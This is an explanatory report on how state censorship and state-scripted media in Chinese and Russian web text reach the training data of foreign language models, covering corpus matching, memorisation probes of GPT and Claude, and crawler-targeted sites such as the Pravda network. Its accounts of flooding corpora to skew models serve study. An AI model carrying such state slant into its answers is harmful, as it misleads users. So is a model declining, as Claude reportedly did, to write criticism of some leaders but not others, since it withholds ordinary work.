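# Whether censored web text carries state information controls into language models built in other countries

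## How state controls change the web text that models learn from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast amount of existing text, most of which its developers collect from the public web. Some governments strongly influence what that web contains by deleting posts, blocking foreign sites, punishing people for what they write and giving newspapers finished articles to print. Developers in other countries collect the resulting text along with everything else, so a model built in California could in principle have gaps or leanings that originated with censors in Beijing or Moscow, without anyone at the company having chosen them. Researchers have studied whether this happens, and how strongly, mostly by looking at China, which has a very large web and very extensive controls.

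ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (July 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, the chatbot answered that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Neither answer is plainly false, and one exchange proves very little, but the chatbot took a position only in English, when nothing except the language of the question had changed. The researchers said they had found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots, so if state control explains the difference, it must work indirectly, through the text the model learned from.

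### From web page to answer

A web page passes through four stages before it can affect an answer: crawling, cleaning, pretraining and post-training.

Crawling means using a program to follow links and save a copy of each page it finds. The best-known public archive of crawled pages is Common Crawl. By February 2024 it held text from more than 250 billion web pages collected over 17 years, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the study behind the ChatGPT example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl. For later models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mention only "publicly available data". Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, think this very likely includes Common Crawl.

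A crawler saves only what a site serves when it visits, so it misses posts that censors have already deleted and often gets little from articles behind a paywall. State-owned news outlets have escaped the financial pressure that has weakened newspapers in democracies, and Waight and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why state outlets so often leave their articles free to read. Some independent publishers, meanwhile, are suing to keep their work out of training data. Official text is therefore overrepresented in the free part of the web, even where nobody has censored anything.

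Raw crawls are full of menus, advertisements and duplicate pages, so researchers and companies clean them. CulturaX, an open dataset, merges several cleaned derivatives of Common Crawl, removes duplicates and sorts the result by language. It contains 6.3 trillion tokens, the units of text a model processes, which can be words, pieces of words or characters. About 190 million of its documents are in Chinese. Official news articles are grammatical and tidy, so filters designed to remove junk are unlikely to reject them.

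Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then has its internal numbers, the weights, adjusted so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. Over a text of T tokens, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t).

This formula depends on how often words appear in a given context, not on whether they are true. Suppose that in the Chinese part of a corpus, a phrase about China's political system is followed by "democratic" 80 times out of 100 and by "authoritarian" the other 20. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a censor deletes half of the 20 critical cases, the best probability for "democratic" rises to 80/90, or about 0.89. If the censor deletes nothing, but a propaganda office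 adds 100 copies of the official "democratic" wording, it rises to 180/200, or 0.9. Real corpora are far more complex, but the arithmetic shows why anyone who can change the proportions of text on the web can influence a model trained on it.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers teach the model how to respond to questions, what to refuse and what tone to take. They show it examples of good answers and have people or other models rate its attempts. This stage can soften or hide what the model learned in pretraining, but it does not train the model from scratch. Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove one particular influence without damaging the model in general.

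A question in Chinese draws on Chinese text more than the same question in English does, mostly because Chinese characters and English words break into different tokens. In training, the Chinese tokens occurred mainly beside other Chinese tokens, so the likeliest continuations of a Chinese question come from Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues point to two findings that fit this explanation: some weights matter chiefly for particular groups of languages, and models give more consistent factual answers across two languages when those languages share more vocabulary. The separation between languages is far from complete, because English dominates most training corpora and seems to act as a kind of internal link between languages. Something a model learned in English can therefore appear in its answers in Chinese, and how often this happens is one of the main things the tests of factual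 knowledge have to establish.

### What the controls take out

Chinese censorship affects text at several stages, and each stage has a different effect on what a crawler can later collect.

The Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking foreign sites, leaves those sites readable to crawlers outside China, but it changes where people write. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, note that users who cannot reach Facebook or Twitter turn to close domestic substitutes such as RenRen and Sina Weibo. Chinese censors can remove what users post on those platforms.

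Some sites also reject posts that contain banned words. Users get round this with puns. For example, the characters for "river crab" sound much like those for "harmonious", so users write them as a sly reference to the official slogan "harmonious society". The criticism survives in coded form, but a model trained on it may never connect it with the plain name of the policy.

Some sites also hold posts for review before publishing them. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites, including 97 of the country's top blogging sites. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 unique posts, all written by hand, and randomised which accounts posted about what. Sixty-six of the sites held at least some posts for review. The sites held 40 per cent of all submissions, and 63 per cent of the held posts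 never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions disappeared before any crawler could collect them. This figure cannot be generalised to all Chinese social media, because the team chose topics from current political news and a third of the posts concerned protests or similar events.

The same team also set up its own social media site inside China, closed to other users, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. Most review relied on keyword lists and was crude. Sites held posts favouring the government for review slightly more often than posts attacking it, apparently because both used the same words.

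Deletion after publication is more precise, because people do most of it by hand. For their 2013 study, King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which were deleted. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics during the first half of 2011, and around 13 per cent disappeared. In three cases they tracked almost in real time, the great majority of deletions came within 24 hours, so a crawler that visits even a few days later will miss most of the posts that censors delete.

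Their larger finding was that censors targeted posts about events that could bring crowds together. Criticism as such made no difference, and even furious attacks on leaders stayed up if they had no link to a gathering crowd. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the team identified 87 of them and traced each to an event. They then compared the percentage of posts deleted during each burst with the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. Deletion during bursts was higher by an average of 27 percentage points for events with what they called collective action potential (protests, riots, people with a record of organising crowds). The difference was −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. One heavily censored burst had no political content and concerned a rush on the shops in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima accident, set off by a false rumour that iodised salt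 protects against radiation.

The 2014 experiment confirmed this with random assignment. Writing about a current collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, whereas supporting or opposing the government had no detectable effect. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, presents the collective-action account alongside a different argument by Tai (2014) that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two accounts may partly describe different things, since Tai's claim is about news and King and colleagues counted social media posts.

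If censors remove whole conversations about an event, both friendly and hostile posts, then deletion alone should leave a training corpus that has little about certain events but is not especially favorable to the government. But the two studies' data date from 2011 and 2013, around the start of Xi Jinping's rule, and control over Chinese media has tightened since. Neither study could measure what people decided not to write.

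That last omission is probably the largest. China requires platforms to tie accounts to a verified identity, a policy called real-name registration, so users who post something forbidden can expect the authorities to know who they are. King and colleagues say that their method misses self-censorship, and they think it reasonable to regard violence, threats and the resulting silence as the most important of the things they could not measure. If fear discourages criticism of leaders more than it discourages praise, self-censorship would tilt the surviving text toward praise, which deletion does not do, on the 2013 and 2014 evidence. A censored corpus is a body of text from which a state has removed content, either directly or by making people censor themselves. Ahmed and colleagues call the surviving pieces "sanitized content", and their definition also includes self-imposed censorship.

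### What the state puts in

Governments also add text, and in China they add it both to social media and to the news.

People had long suspected the Chinese government of paying commentators to argue its case on social media while posing as ordinary citizens. The commentators were nicknamed the "50 cent party" after their supposed fee per post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger made it possible to measure this activity by publishing two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 such posts in the emails. Nearly all came from government offices, whose staff seem to have written them as part of their jobs, with no sign of a fee per post.

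The content surprised the researchers, among others. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. About 80 per cent of the full set was what the team called cheerleading: patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs, and good wishes for the nation. Another 14 per cent was mild praise or suggestions on uncontroversial subjects. The posts came in coordinated bursts, including one of 1,100 posts immediately after deadly riots in Xinjiang, which supports the team's view that the aim is to change the subject. For the whole country, the team estimated about 448 million fabricated posts a year. That figure was extrapolated in several steps from one district's emails, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The finding on content has firmer support. The team also examined 167,977 further posts from the Weibo accounts named in the leak, which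 nobody had selected for reporting to superiors. Cheerleading still made up about half of these, and argument only 6 per cent.

A model trained on such posts would learn from a great deal of warmth about China and very few rebuttals of its critics. News is more likely to supply ready-made positions on political questions, and the state's role in it has been growing. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), by Hannah Waight and three colleagues, measured "scripted propaganda", government-written articles that newspapers must reprint with light changes. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy and institutions, the team took more than 11 million articles published by 46 party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. They looked for near-identical articles that ran on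 the same day in ten or more of the papers, and checked the pattern against over a thousand leaked propaganda directives. Ordinary syndicated articles, such as weather and football reports, rarely appear in that many papers on the same day.

On 90 per cent of days, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least some scripted material. Over the decade, scripted material rose from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent of their front pages, and papers altered the scripts less and less. Across all pages of party papers, the share rose only from 6.1 to 7.8 per cent. For commercial papers, SCCEI gives two inconsistent pairs of figures, 4 to 6 per cent and 2 to 4 per cent, both well below the roughly 20 per cent reached on party papers' front pages.

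These averages hide how unevenly the scripts are spread across subjects, which matters most for a model. Scripts made up 40.6 per cent of articles on diplomacy and around 20 per cent of those on national politics and ideology, but less than 1 per cent of those on business and lifestyle. A chatbot answering a question in Chinese about foreign policy therefore draws on far more state-scripted text than one answering a question about cooking.

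Scripted articles can also fill the gap left by censorship. The team tracked COVID-19 coverage in 708 newspapers from the end of December 2019. For most of the period before the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January, the newspapers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, nearly all of them scripted. Within weeks, the daily count was above 10,000. Chinese news from early January 2020 that is collected later will therefore contain almost only the government's account of the disease.

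After state-scripted news is printed, other sites copy it. *From platform carnival to official discourse*, a 2026 paper on Chinese online news, cites research on more than a thousand news portals in which a story from even a small site could spread across the whole network once the big portals reposted it. The state also limits which outlets the portals may copy. Since 2015 the internet regulator has published a list of approved news sources, last updated in 2025, which China Media Project says is meant to curb the sharing of reports from unauthorised outlets. Between 2012 and 2019, about a tenth of the headline stories on the homepage of Sina.com, one of the most popular portals, came from scripts. Cleaning removes many duplicate pages from training data, but a lightly edited article surrounded by a different site's menus and advertisements can count as a new document. Waight and colleagues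 found more than three million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX that share long runs of wording with state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it.

### Removal and flooding predict different faults

Removal and flooding can both shift the balance of opinion in a corpus, as the arithmetic above showed, but they differ in how they affect the facts a model can learn. Flooding leaves the inconvenient document in place and surrounds it with others. A model trained on the result may still learn what happened, but its phrasing will come from the text that appeared most often. Removal, if thorough, leaves nothing to learn from. No amount of training on mainland Chinese forums will teach a model about a village protest if censors deleted every mention of it within a day.

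So removal should show up first as missing knowledge, and only in the language in which the text was deleted. Pan and Xu argue in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that after decades of deletion, information about collective action events is largely absent from Chinese digital text, and models that learn from it will have gaps. Flooding should show up as official wording and a friendlier tone. Waight and colleagues expect it to work best when an institution produces a critical mass of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. Newspapers that reprint central scripts with ever fewer changes meet the second condition almost perfectly.

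Removal and flooding occur together, and researchers can seldom tell from a single odd answer which one caused it. Comparing a model's answers across languages helps identify removal, because a fact deleted from the mainland Chinese web may survive in English or in the Traditional characters standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The best clue to flooding is distinctive wording that a researcher can trace to a source.

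### Four outcomes and several possible causes

Studies of this subject measure different things under similar names. Four outcomes need to stay apart.

Slant is how favourably an answer presents a government, its leaders or its institutions. Hedging is answering without commitment where a plainer answer is available, as ChatGPT did in Chinese on the question of democracy. Refusal is declining to address the question. Factual coverage is the range of events, people and facts that a model can state correctly when asked in a given language. Pan and Xu apply a strict minimum for coverage, so an answer about Gao Yu, for instance, must include that she is a journalist who was arrested.

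Any of these can change without the others changing. An answer may present a government favorably using only correct facts. A model may refuse to discuss an event because of post-training, even though it learned about the event in detail during pretraining. Hedging can look like fairness, since careful writers also hedge on disputed questions. It counts as a symptom only when the same model gives a firmer answer to the same question under other conditions.

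A model's response also does not show what caused it. The Associated Press story also covers a study by the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta. The board asked ten commercial models, in English, to write political criticism. Claude was willing to write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The board said it could not tell whether this difference reflected bias in the training data or a company's worry about legal risk in countries that punish such pamphlets.

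Training text is only one of several routes by which a state can affect what a model writes. The most direct is to regulate the developer, as China does by requiring companies to keep certain content out of their models' answers. Faults from this source should appear in that developer's models whatever language the user writes in. Some chatbots also search the web before answering and base their replies on the results. State media may then shape an answer even if the model never learned from them, and the effect should disappear when the user turns search off. Developers can also build on someone else's model, either by training it further or by using its answers as training text for their own. A company far from China could acquire Chinese restrictions this way without collecting any censored pages, and its model's faults should then resemble those of the model it built on.

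Models' answers in Chinese and English may also differ for a reason that involves no state action. People who write in Chinese may think better of China, on average, than people who write in English, as one might expect of most countries and their languages. Waight and colleagues describe separating this general sentiment from the influence of state media as their main task. A difference between Chinese and English answers is therefore a reason to investigate, and it becomes stronger evidence of state influence when supported by a comparison whose result general sentiment can't explain.

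### How researchers judge pairs of answers

Most of the evidence on slant comes from one procedure. Researchers ask the same question twice, changing one thing, such as the language of the question or the text on which the model trained, and have a judge pick the more favourable answer. This is easier than scoring a single answer from one to ten, which gives unstable results because people disagree about what a seven is. When only the language or script changes, the procedure is called a paired-prompt audit.

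A judge who can see that one answer is in Chinese may guess what the researchers hope to find. To prevent this, Waight and colleagues translated the Chinese answer into English and paired it with the English original, then translated the English answer into Chinese and paired it with the Chinese original. Judges could then compare the answers in either language without labels. Translation might itself make a text sound warmer or cooler, but using both pairs partly guards against this because each answer is translated in one pair and original in the other.

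Results are usually summarised as a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer from one particular side. If judges pick the Chinese-prompted answer in 60 of 80 pairs, its win rate is 75 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent means no consistent difference. The win rate measures how often one side comes out ahead, not by how much, so 90 per cent could reflect large differences or barely visible ones. It also combines two of the four outcomes, hedging and slant. If one answer says plainly that China is not a democracy and the other says it depends on definitions, most judges would call the second more favourable, and the hedging would be counted as slant. Refusals are usually left out because they leave nothing to compare. People may also speak more kindly of everything in one language than in another, so a sound design includes control questions about unrelated countries,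 where the win rate should stay close to 50 per cent.

The judge may be a person or another language model. Waight and colleagues used nine research assistants for one preregistered audit and models for the larger ones. The question was "Which response reflects more positively on" followed by the country's name. Model judges are cheap enough to compare thousands of pairs, but they may also share the leanings under study. Here GPT-4o judged answers from OpenAI's models, and Claude Opus judged those from Anthropic's. The team had three people label a random sample, took the majority verdict as correct, and used it to adjust the estimates for the model's errors. The results barely changed, which is reassuring about these judges on these questions but doesn't show that model judges are reliable elsewhere.

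The procedure needs only a list of questions and a judge, so anyone can repeat it when a new model comes out. It also has to be repeated to stay current. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* explains that the *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and that the companies had essentially retired every model in its figures by the time it appeared. The researchers reran their tests on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and added recent models from DeepSeek and Grok.

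## What has been found inside training corpora

The most direct evidence comes from open corpora, whose text anyone can inspect. Waight and colleagues searched the 189,486,611 Chinese documents in CulturaX for state-coordinated media, using two reference collections. The first was the 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 (423,134 without duplicates) that their earlier work had traced to government scripts. The second was 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

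### Matching five words at a time

Because a web page rarely contains a newspaper article and nothing else, the team did not look for exact copies. They cut every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents share. If each sequence occurs only once in a document, the measure, called cosine similarity, is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

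In an invented example, sentence A is "the meeting stressed the need to maintain social stability" and sentence B is "local officials stressed the need to maintain social stability today". A contains five sequences of five words, and B contains six. They share three: "stressed the need to maintain", "the need to maintain social" and "need to maintain social stability". The similarity is 3/√30, or about 0.55. Replacing "maintain" with "protect" in B breaks all three shared sequences and reduces the similarity to zero. The measure therefore detects copied wording but misses paraphrase, even when the message is exactly the same.

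Length also affects the similarity score. If a state article has 400 sequences and a web page with 1,600 sequences copies 160 of them, the similarity is 160/√(400 × 1,600), or 0.2. The team used 0.2 as its cut-off, so a page can count as a match when only a tenth of it comes from the state article.

They set the threshold at 0.2 after two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. Some matches are certainly false, but even among the weakest, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 per cent of pairs and the other in 94.8 per cent. Both saw it more often at higher scores.

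About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese total. Pages about football and the weather matched at around the same rate. Among pages that named Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword.

The keywords probably account for part of that range. A document counted as a page about a Central Committee plenum only if it contained the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and few people use all three in a casual post. A page about Xi Jinping only had to contain his name. But a chatbot answering a question about a plenum will draw mainly on pages with those terms, so for political questions the keyword rates are more informative than the overall 1.64 per cent.

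The reference collections cover only a small part of what the Chinese state publishes. The team therefore also matched a 5 per cent sample of CulturaX against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts of the nightly news on state television. Match rates were consistently higher than with the original collections, even for football and the weather. Xinhua also reports ordinary news, so this check measures the reach of state-run media rather than of propaganda in particular.

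### Why blocking domains would miss most of it

A developer who wanted to exclude this text might start by blocking the websites of the Chinese government and press. Waight and colleagues tested how much this would remove by looking for documents from government addresses and 3,383 mainland news sites. Blocking them all would remove only 12.2 per cent of the matching documents. It would also discard 7.64 per cent of all Chinese documents, and by my arithmetic only about one in forty of the discarded pages would be a match.

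The list of addresses is incomplete, so blocking sites would remove somewhat more of the matching text than these figures suggest. But the matches are spread across many sites, and the ten domains with the most matches together supply only about 21,400 of the 3.1 million. Those ten include a news site owned by the Beijing party committee (4,059 pages), Xinhua (3,333) and the central government (2,167), as well as a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

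Most of the matching pages are not reprints. When the assistants compared the main subject of a web page with that of a scripted article, their most common answer was that there was no single subject to compare, usually because the page combined several pieces of content. The team thinks that crawlers collect outlets that have to print the scripts, and that standard official phrases also spread across the Chinese internet into pages that people wrote without being ordered to. They consider the spread of phrases more common. Much of the "state media" in CulturaX is therefore official language on other people's websites, which a developer could find only by comparing the text.

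### Two comparisons with Wikipedia

The team's best-known figure is that matches to state-coordinated media outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The matches make up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, and pages with a Wikipedia address make up 0.0402 per cent. The ratio counts state text found on any website, but Wikipedia text only when it is on Wikipedia itself. CulturaX's makers also removed duplicates, so where another site had copied a Wikipedia article, the surviving copy may have the other site's address.

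The team's second comparison is fairer than the first because it applies the same method to both sides, and it still shows a large difference. The team searched CulturaX for text matching 745,640 Wikipedia articles in Simplified Chinese, using the same five-word method and cut-off as for state-coordinated media. They found that 0.13 per cent of CulturaX matched, about a twelfth of the rate for state-coordinated media, although the two reference collections are similar in size.

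### Presence is not quantity

Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages from 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. This count is a poor measure of how much text from these sites is in the archive, because a domain with one archived page counts as much as a domain with a million.

The best source for the amount of state media text from many countries is WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) describe in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* how they extracted it from two cleaned versions of Common Crawl, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. They identified the articles by web address, using a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control over state and public media.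 Their definition of "state media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also report how much of the material comes from outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

| Language | Share of pages from state media (%) | Part of that share from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Turkmen | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
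| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 74.8 |

The high shares are in languages with little text online. FineWeb-2 has only about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, compared with 636 million in Chinese, so a few outlets that publish a lot can account for much of the Uyghur text.

The Uyghur figure is larger than the Chinese state's share. About two-fifths of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets with no control rating, and these must be from other countries because every page from China's outlets is rated as controlled. By the same reasoning, the unrated part of the Belarusian share must come from outside Belarus. The database has also rated the United States' foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled since 2025, so the rating does not always mean authoritarian control.

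The low Chinese figure depends on counting pages by web address. China's outlets supply at most 419,000 pages in FineWeb-2, less than 0.07 per cent of its Chinese text, while a search by wording matched 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The two corpora differ, and the worldwide list has only 1,183 addresses, but a gap this large fits the finding that most state wording arrives through sites that state outlets don't run.

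Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, and independent state media fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Most of the change since 2024 comes from independent publishers refusing crawlers. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which exaggerates the trend a little. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

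Some governments also publish far more for foreigners than their opponents do. The dataset has 215,984 different English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. When the team sorted the factual statements in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 topics contained statements from the Russian side only. On most topics concerning Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95 and 99 per cent of the statements. In articles written in Russian and Ukrainian, by contrast, the two sides made nearly the same number of statements. Independent outlets and private newspapers also write about Crimea, so the mixture in the whole training corpus would be less lopsided.

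### When a model reads state media before answering

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving articles from this collection affects a model's answers. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in English and in the claimants' languages. The model had to choose which claimant a territory belongs to. In one arrangement, the model retrieved only Russian state media for a question in Russian and only Ukrainian state media for a question in Ukrainian. In another, it drew on a pool of articles from all the claimants for every question.

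To measure bias between languages, the team compared the answers with Wikipedia's. If answers in the language of the country that controls a territory agree with Wikipedia 80 per cent of the time, and answers in the other claimants' languages only 40 per cent, the bias is (80 − 40)/40, or 100 per cent. For two of the four models, Command-R and the small Llama 3.1 8B, bias exceeded 100 per cent when the only articles retrieved for each question were in English and from its own country's state media. Articles in the country's own language produced less divergence. This may be because governments write more one-sidedly for foreigners, or because models absorb a slanted view more readily from English; the experiment cannot separate the two.

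Pooling the claimants' articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. Retrieving from state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 combinations of model and source, left it roughly unchanged in six and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight settings, which is unsurprising because agreement was measured against Wikipedia. All four models date from 2024, and the result concerns only search.

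### Sites built for crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, tracked how many of these articles reached the web archive Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy in bulk.

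A search that checked only for presence would have given the same result in both years. But 40,000 pages is tiny compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly crawl. DFRLab expects such a concentration to "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The page count doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers filter the data and remove duplicates before training. Finding out whether chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives requires testing their answers. The growth is well documented and is a reason to repeat the count.

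Other operations have failed for technical reasons. Glassbridge, a set of websites run by Chinese public relations firms, spreads Chinese state media under other names. Its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's program does not run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without the articles. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any.

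### Ready-made Chinese corpora

A foreign developer can also acquire controlled text by downloading a corpus that someone in the Chinese-speaking world has already assembled. Waight and colleagues, for example, took their Xuexi Qiangguo articles from MNBVC, a very large Chinese text collection on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. MNBVC keeps the app's articles in a single file, in a folder named "gov". Anyone who trains on the whole collection includes nearly 200,000 articles that the party selected, though the label makes them unusually easy to leave out.

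Censorship by removal can also reach a model through its training data. For a later test, the same team took users' questions from an open archive of Chinese training text that includes material from Baidu Zhidao, a mainland question-and-answer site. A copy of a moderated site contains only what the moderators left up, and the developer can't learn from folder names what they took down.

### Testing what closed models have memorised

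Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search the training text of GPT or Claude. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost word for word, and researchers can use these to infer what the text contained. In their second study, in January 2025, Waight and colleagues used this method on five models from the two companies.

They first needed phrases that a model was likely to have memorised. Memorisation is rare, and they cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, can reproduce about 1 per cent of its training data. It is more common in larger models and for repeated text, so the team looked for 20-word phrases that recur in state-coordinated media and seldom appear elsewhere. They selected 1,000 with lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the features that best separate two groups. For comparison, they selected a similar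 number of phrases typical of the rest of Chinese CulturaX.

Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and had to continue it. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each model gave its most likely continuation. They then counted the characters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the continuation into the real ending, and divided by the length of the longer text. A result of 0 means an exact copy. They counted anything under 0.4 as memorised, so up to seven characters could differ in a 20-character ending. A hand check of 110 pairs supported this cut-off.

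The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the comparison phrases. One state-coordinated phrase lists party slogans, including the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". One of the comparison phrases comes from the portal Sina's disclaimer that publishing an article does not mean endorsing it.

The team deliberately picked the phrases most likely to be memorised, so these percentages do not estimate how much of the training data is state media. A more basic problem is that a model could learn a slogan from schoolbooks, company websites or critics quoting it, without seeing a scripted article. The team partly answers this by showing that the state phrases are less predictable than the comparison phrases, so the models were not simply completing easier text. With 30-word phrases, every model they report completed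 more state phrases than comparison phrases, except GPT-3.5, which completed slightly fewer.

The team ran a stricter test with longer passages. They took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude Sonnet one. These were a tiny fraction of the attempts, but the team aimed to show that at least some full scripted articles were in the training data.

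Some of the 50 passages are more convincing than others. One passage, about the launch of a cargo spacecraft in 2017, begins with a photo caption that the article then repeats, so a model could copy most of the ending from the prompt. Several others are Xi Jinping's messages of condolence to foreign leaders, which follow a fixed formula. Passages with specific endings that don't appear in the prompt are better evidence. Claude Opus, for example, continued a passage about training legal officials without getting a character wrong. A few such cases are enough to show that the models learned from this text or from close copies of it, but they don't show where the copies were published.

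DFRLab ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta with no post-training. When given the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also recalled a press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN that had appeared on Glassbridge sites. Press releases usually appear in many places, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

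Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, and the test cannot show which. The test was also inconclusive for the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

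### Counting what is no longer there

Each of these methods starts with a scripted article, a list of addresses or the first half of a phrase that the researcher already has. They can find text a state has added, but not posts that were deleted or never written, because those leave nothing to match. There is therefore no figure for missing text comparable to the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX.

A researcher can measure how much censored text is missing from a training corpus only with a separate record of what was posted, such as the posts that King and colleagues saved in 2011 before censors could delete them. Searching the corpus for those posts would show how many survive as quotations or copies on other sites. Censors deleted about 13 per cent of the posts, but that figure is not an estimate of how much text censorship removed from the corpus, because crawlers would have missed many of the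 posts anyway.

Researchers can also compare a censored source with a freer one on the same subjects. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia from mainland China, with Chinese Wikipedia. Language software trained on each encyclopedia linked very different adjectives to concepts that the Communist Party censors. The comparison doesn't measure how many sentences are missing, and the differences may partly reflect the encyclopedias' different writers.

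News is easier to check because articles have dates. The *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* is a public index of about 1.36 billion Common Crawl news articles published between August 2016 and April 2026. Anyone can use it to count how often a phrase occurs. A researcher could take an event that foreign newspapers covered heavily and look for days when mainland Chinese outlets should have mentioned it but did not.

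Even a clear gap in a corpus would not by itself show censorship, because text goes missing for other reasons. Glassbridge's articles are absent because of how its pages load, and independent English-language outlets have largely disappeared from recent crawls because their owners refused access. Before attributing a gap to the Chinese state, a researcher would have to check that the crawler could reach the relevant sites and that the corpus includes their coverage of other events from the same week.

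## Experiments that change the training text

Finding state-coordinated media in a corpus does not show that it changes what a model writes. To test whether it does, researchers have to train models on different texts, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Doing this repeatedly with a model the size of GPT or Claude would cost far too much, and the companies don't publish enough about their training for others to reproduce it. Experiments so far have instead used older and simpler language software, extra training for a finished model, or small models trained from scratch on altered text, usually about something other than politics.

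### Two Chinese encyclopedias

The earliest of these comparisons, in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), was between word embeddings trained on the mainland encyclopedia Baidu Baike and embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia.

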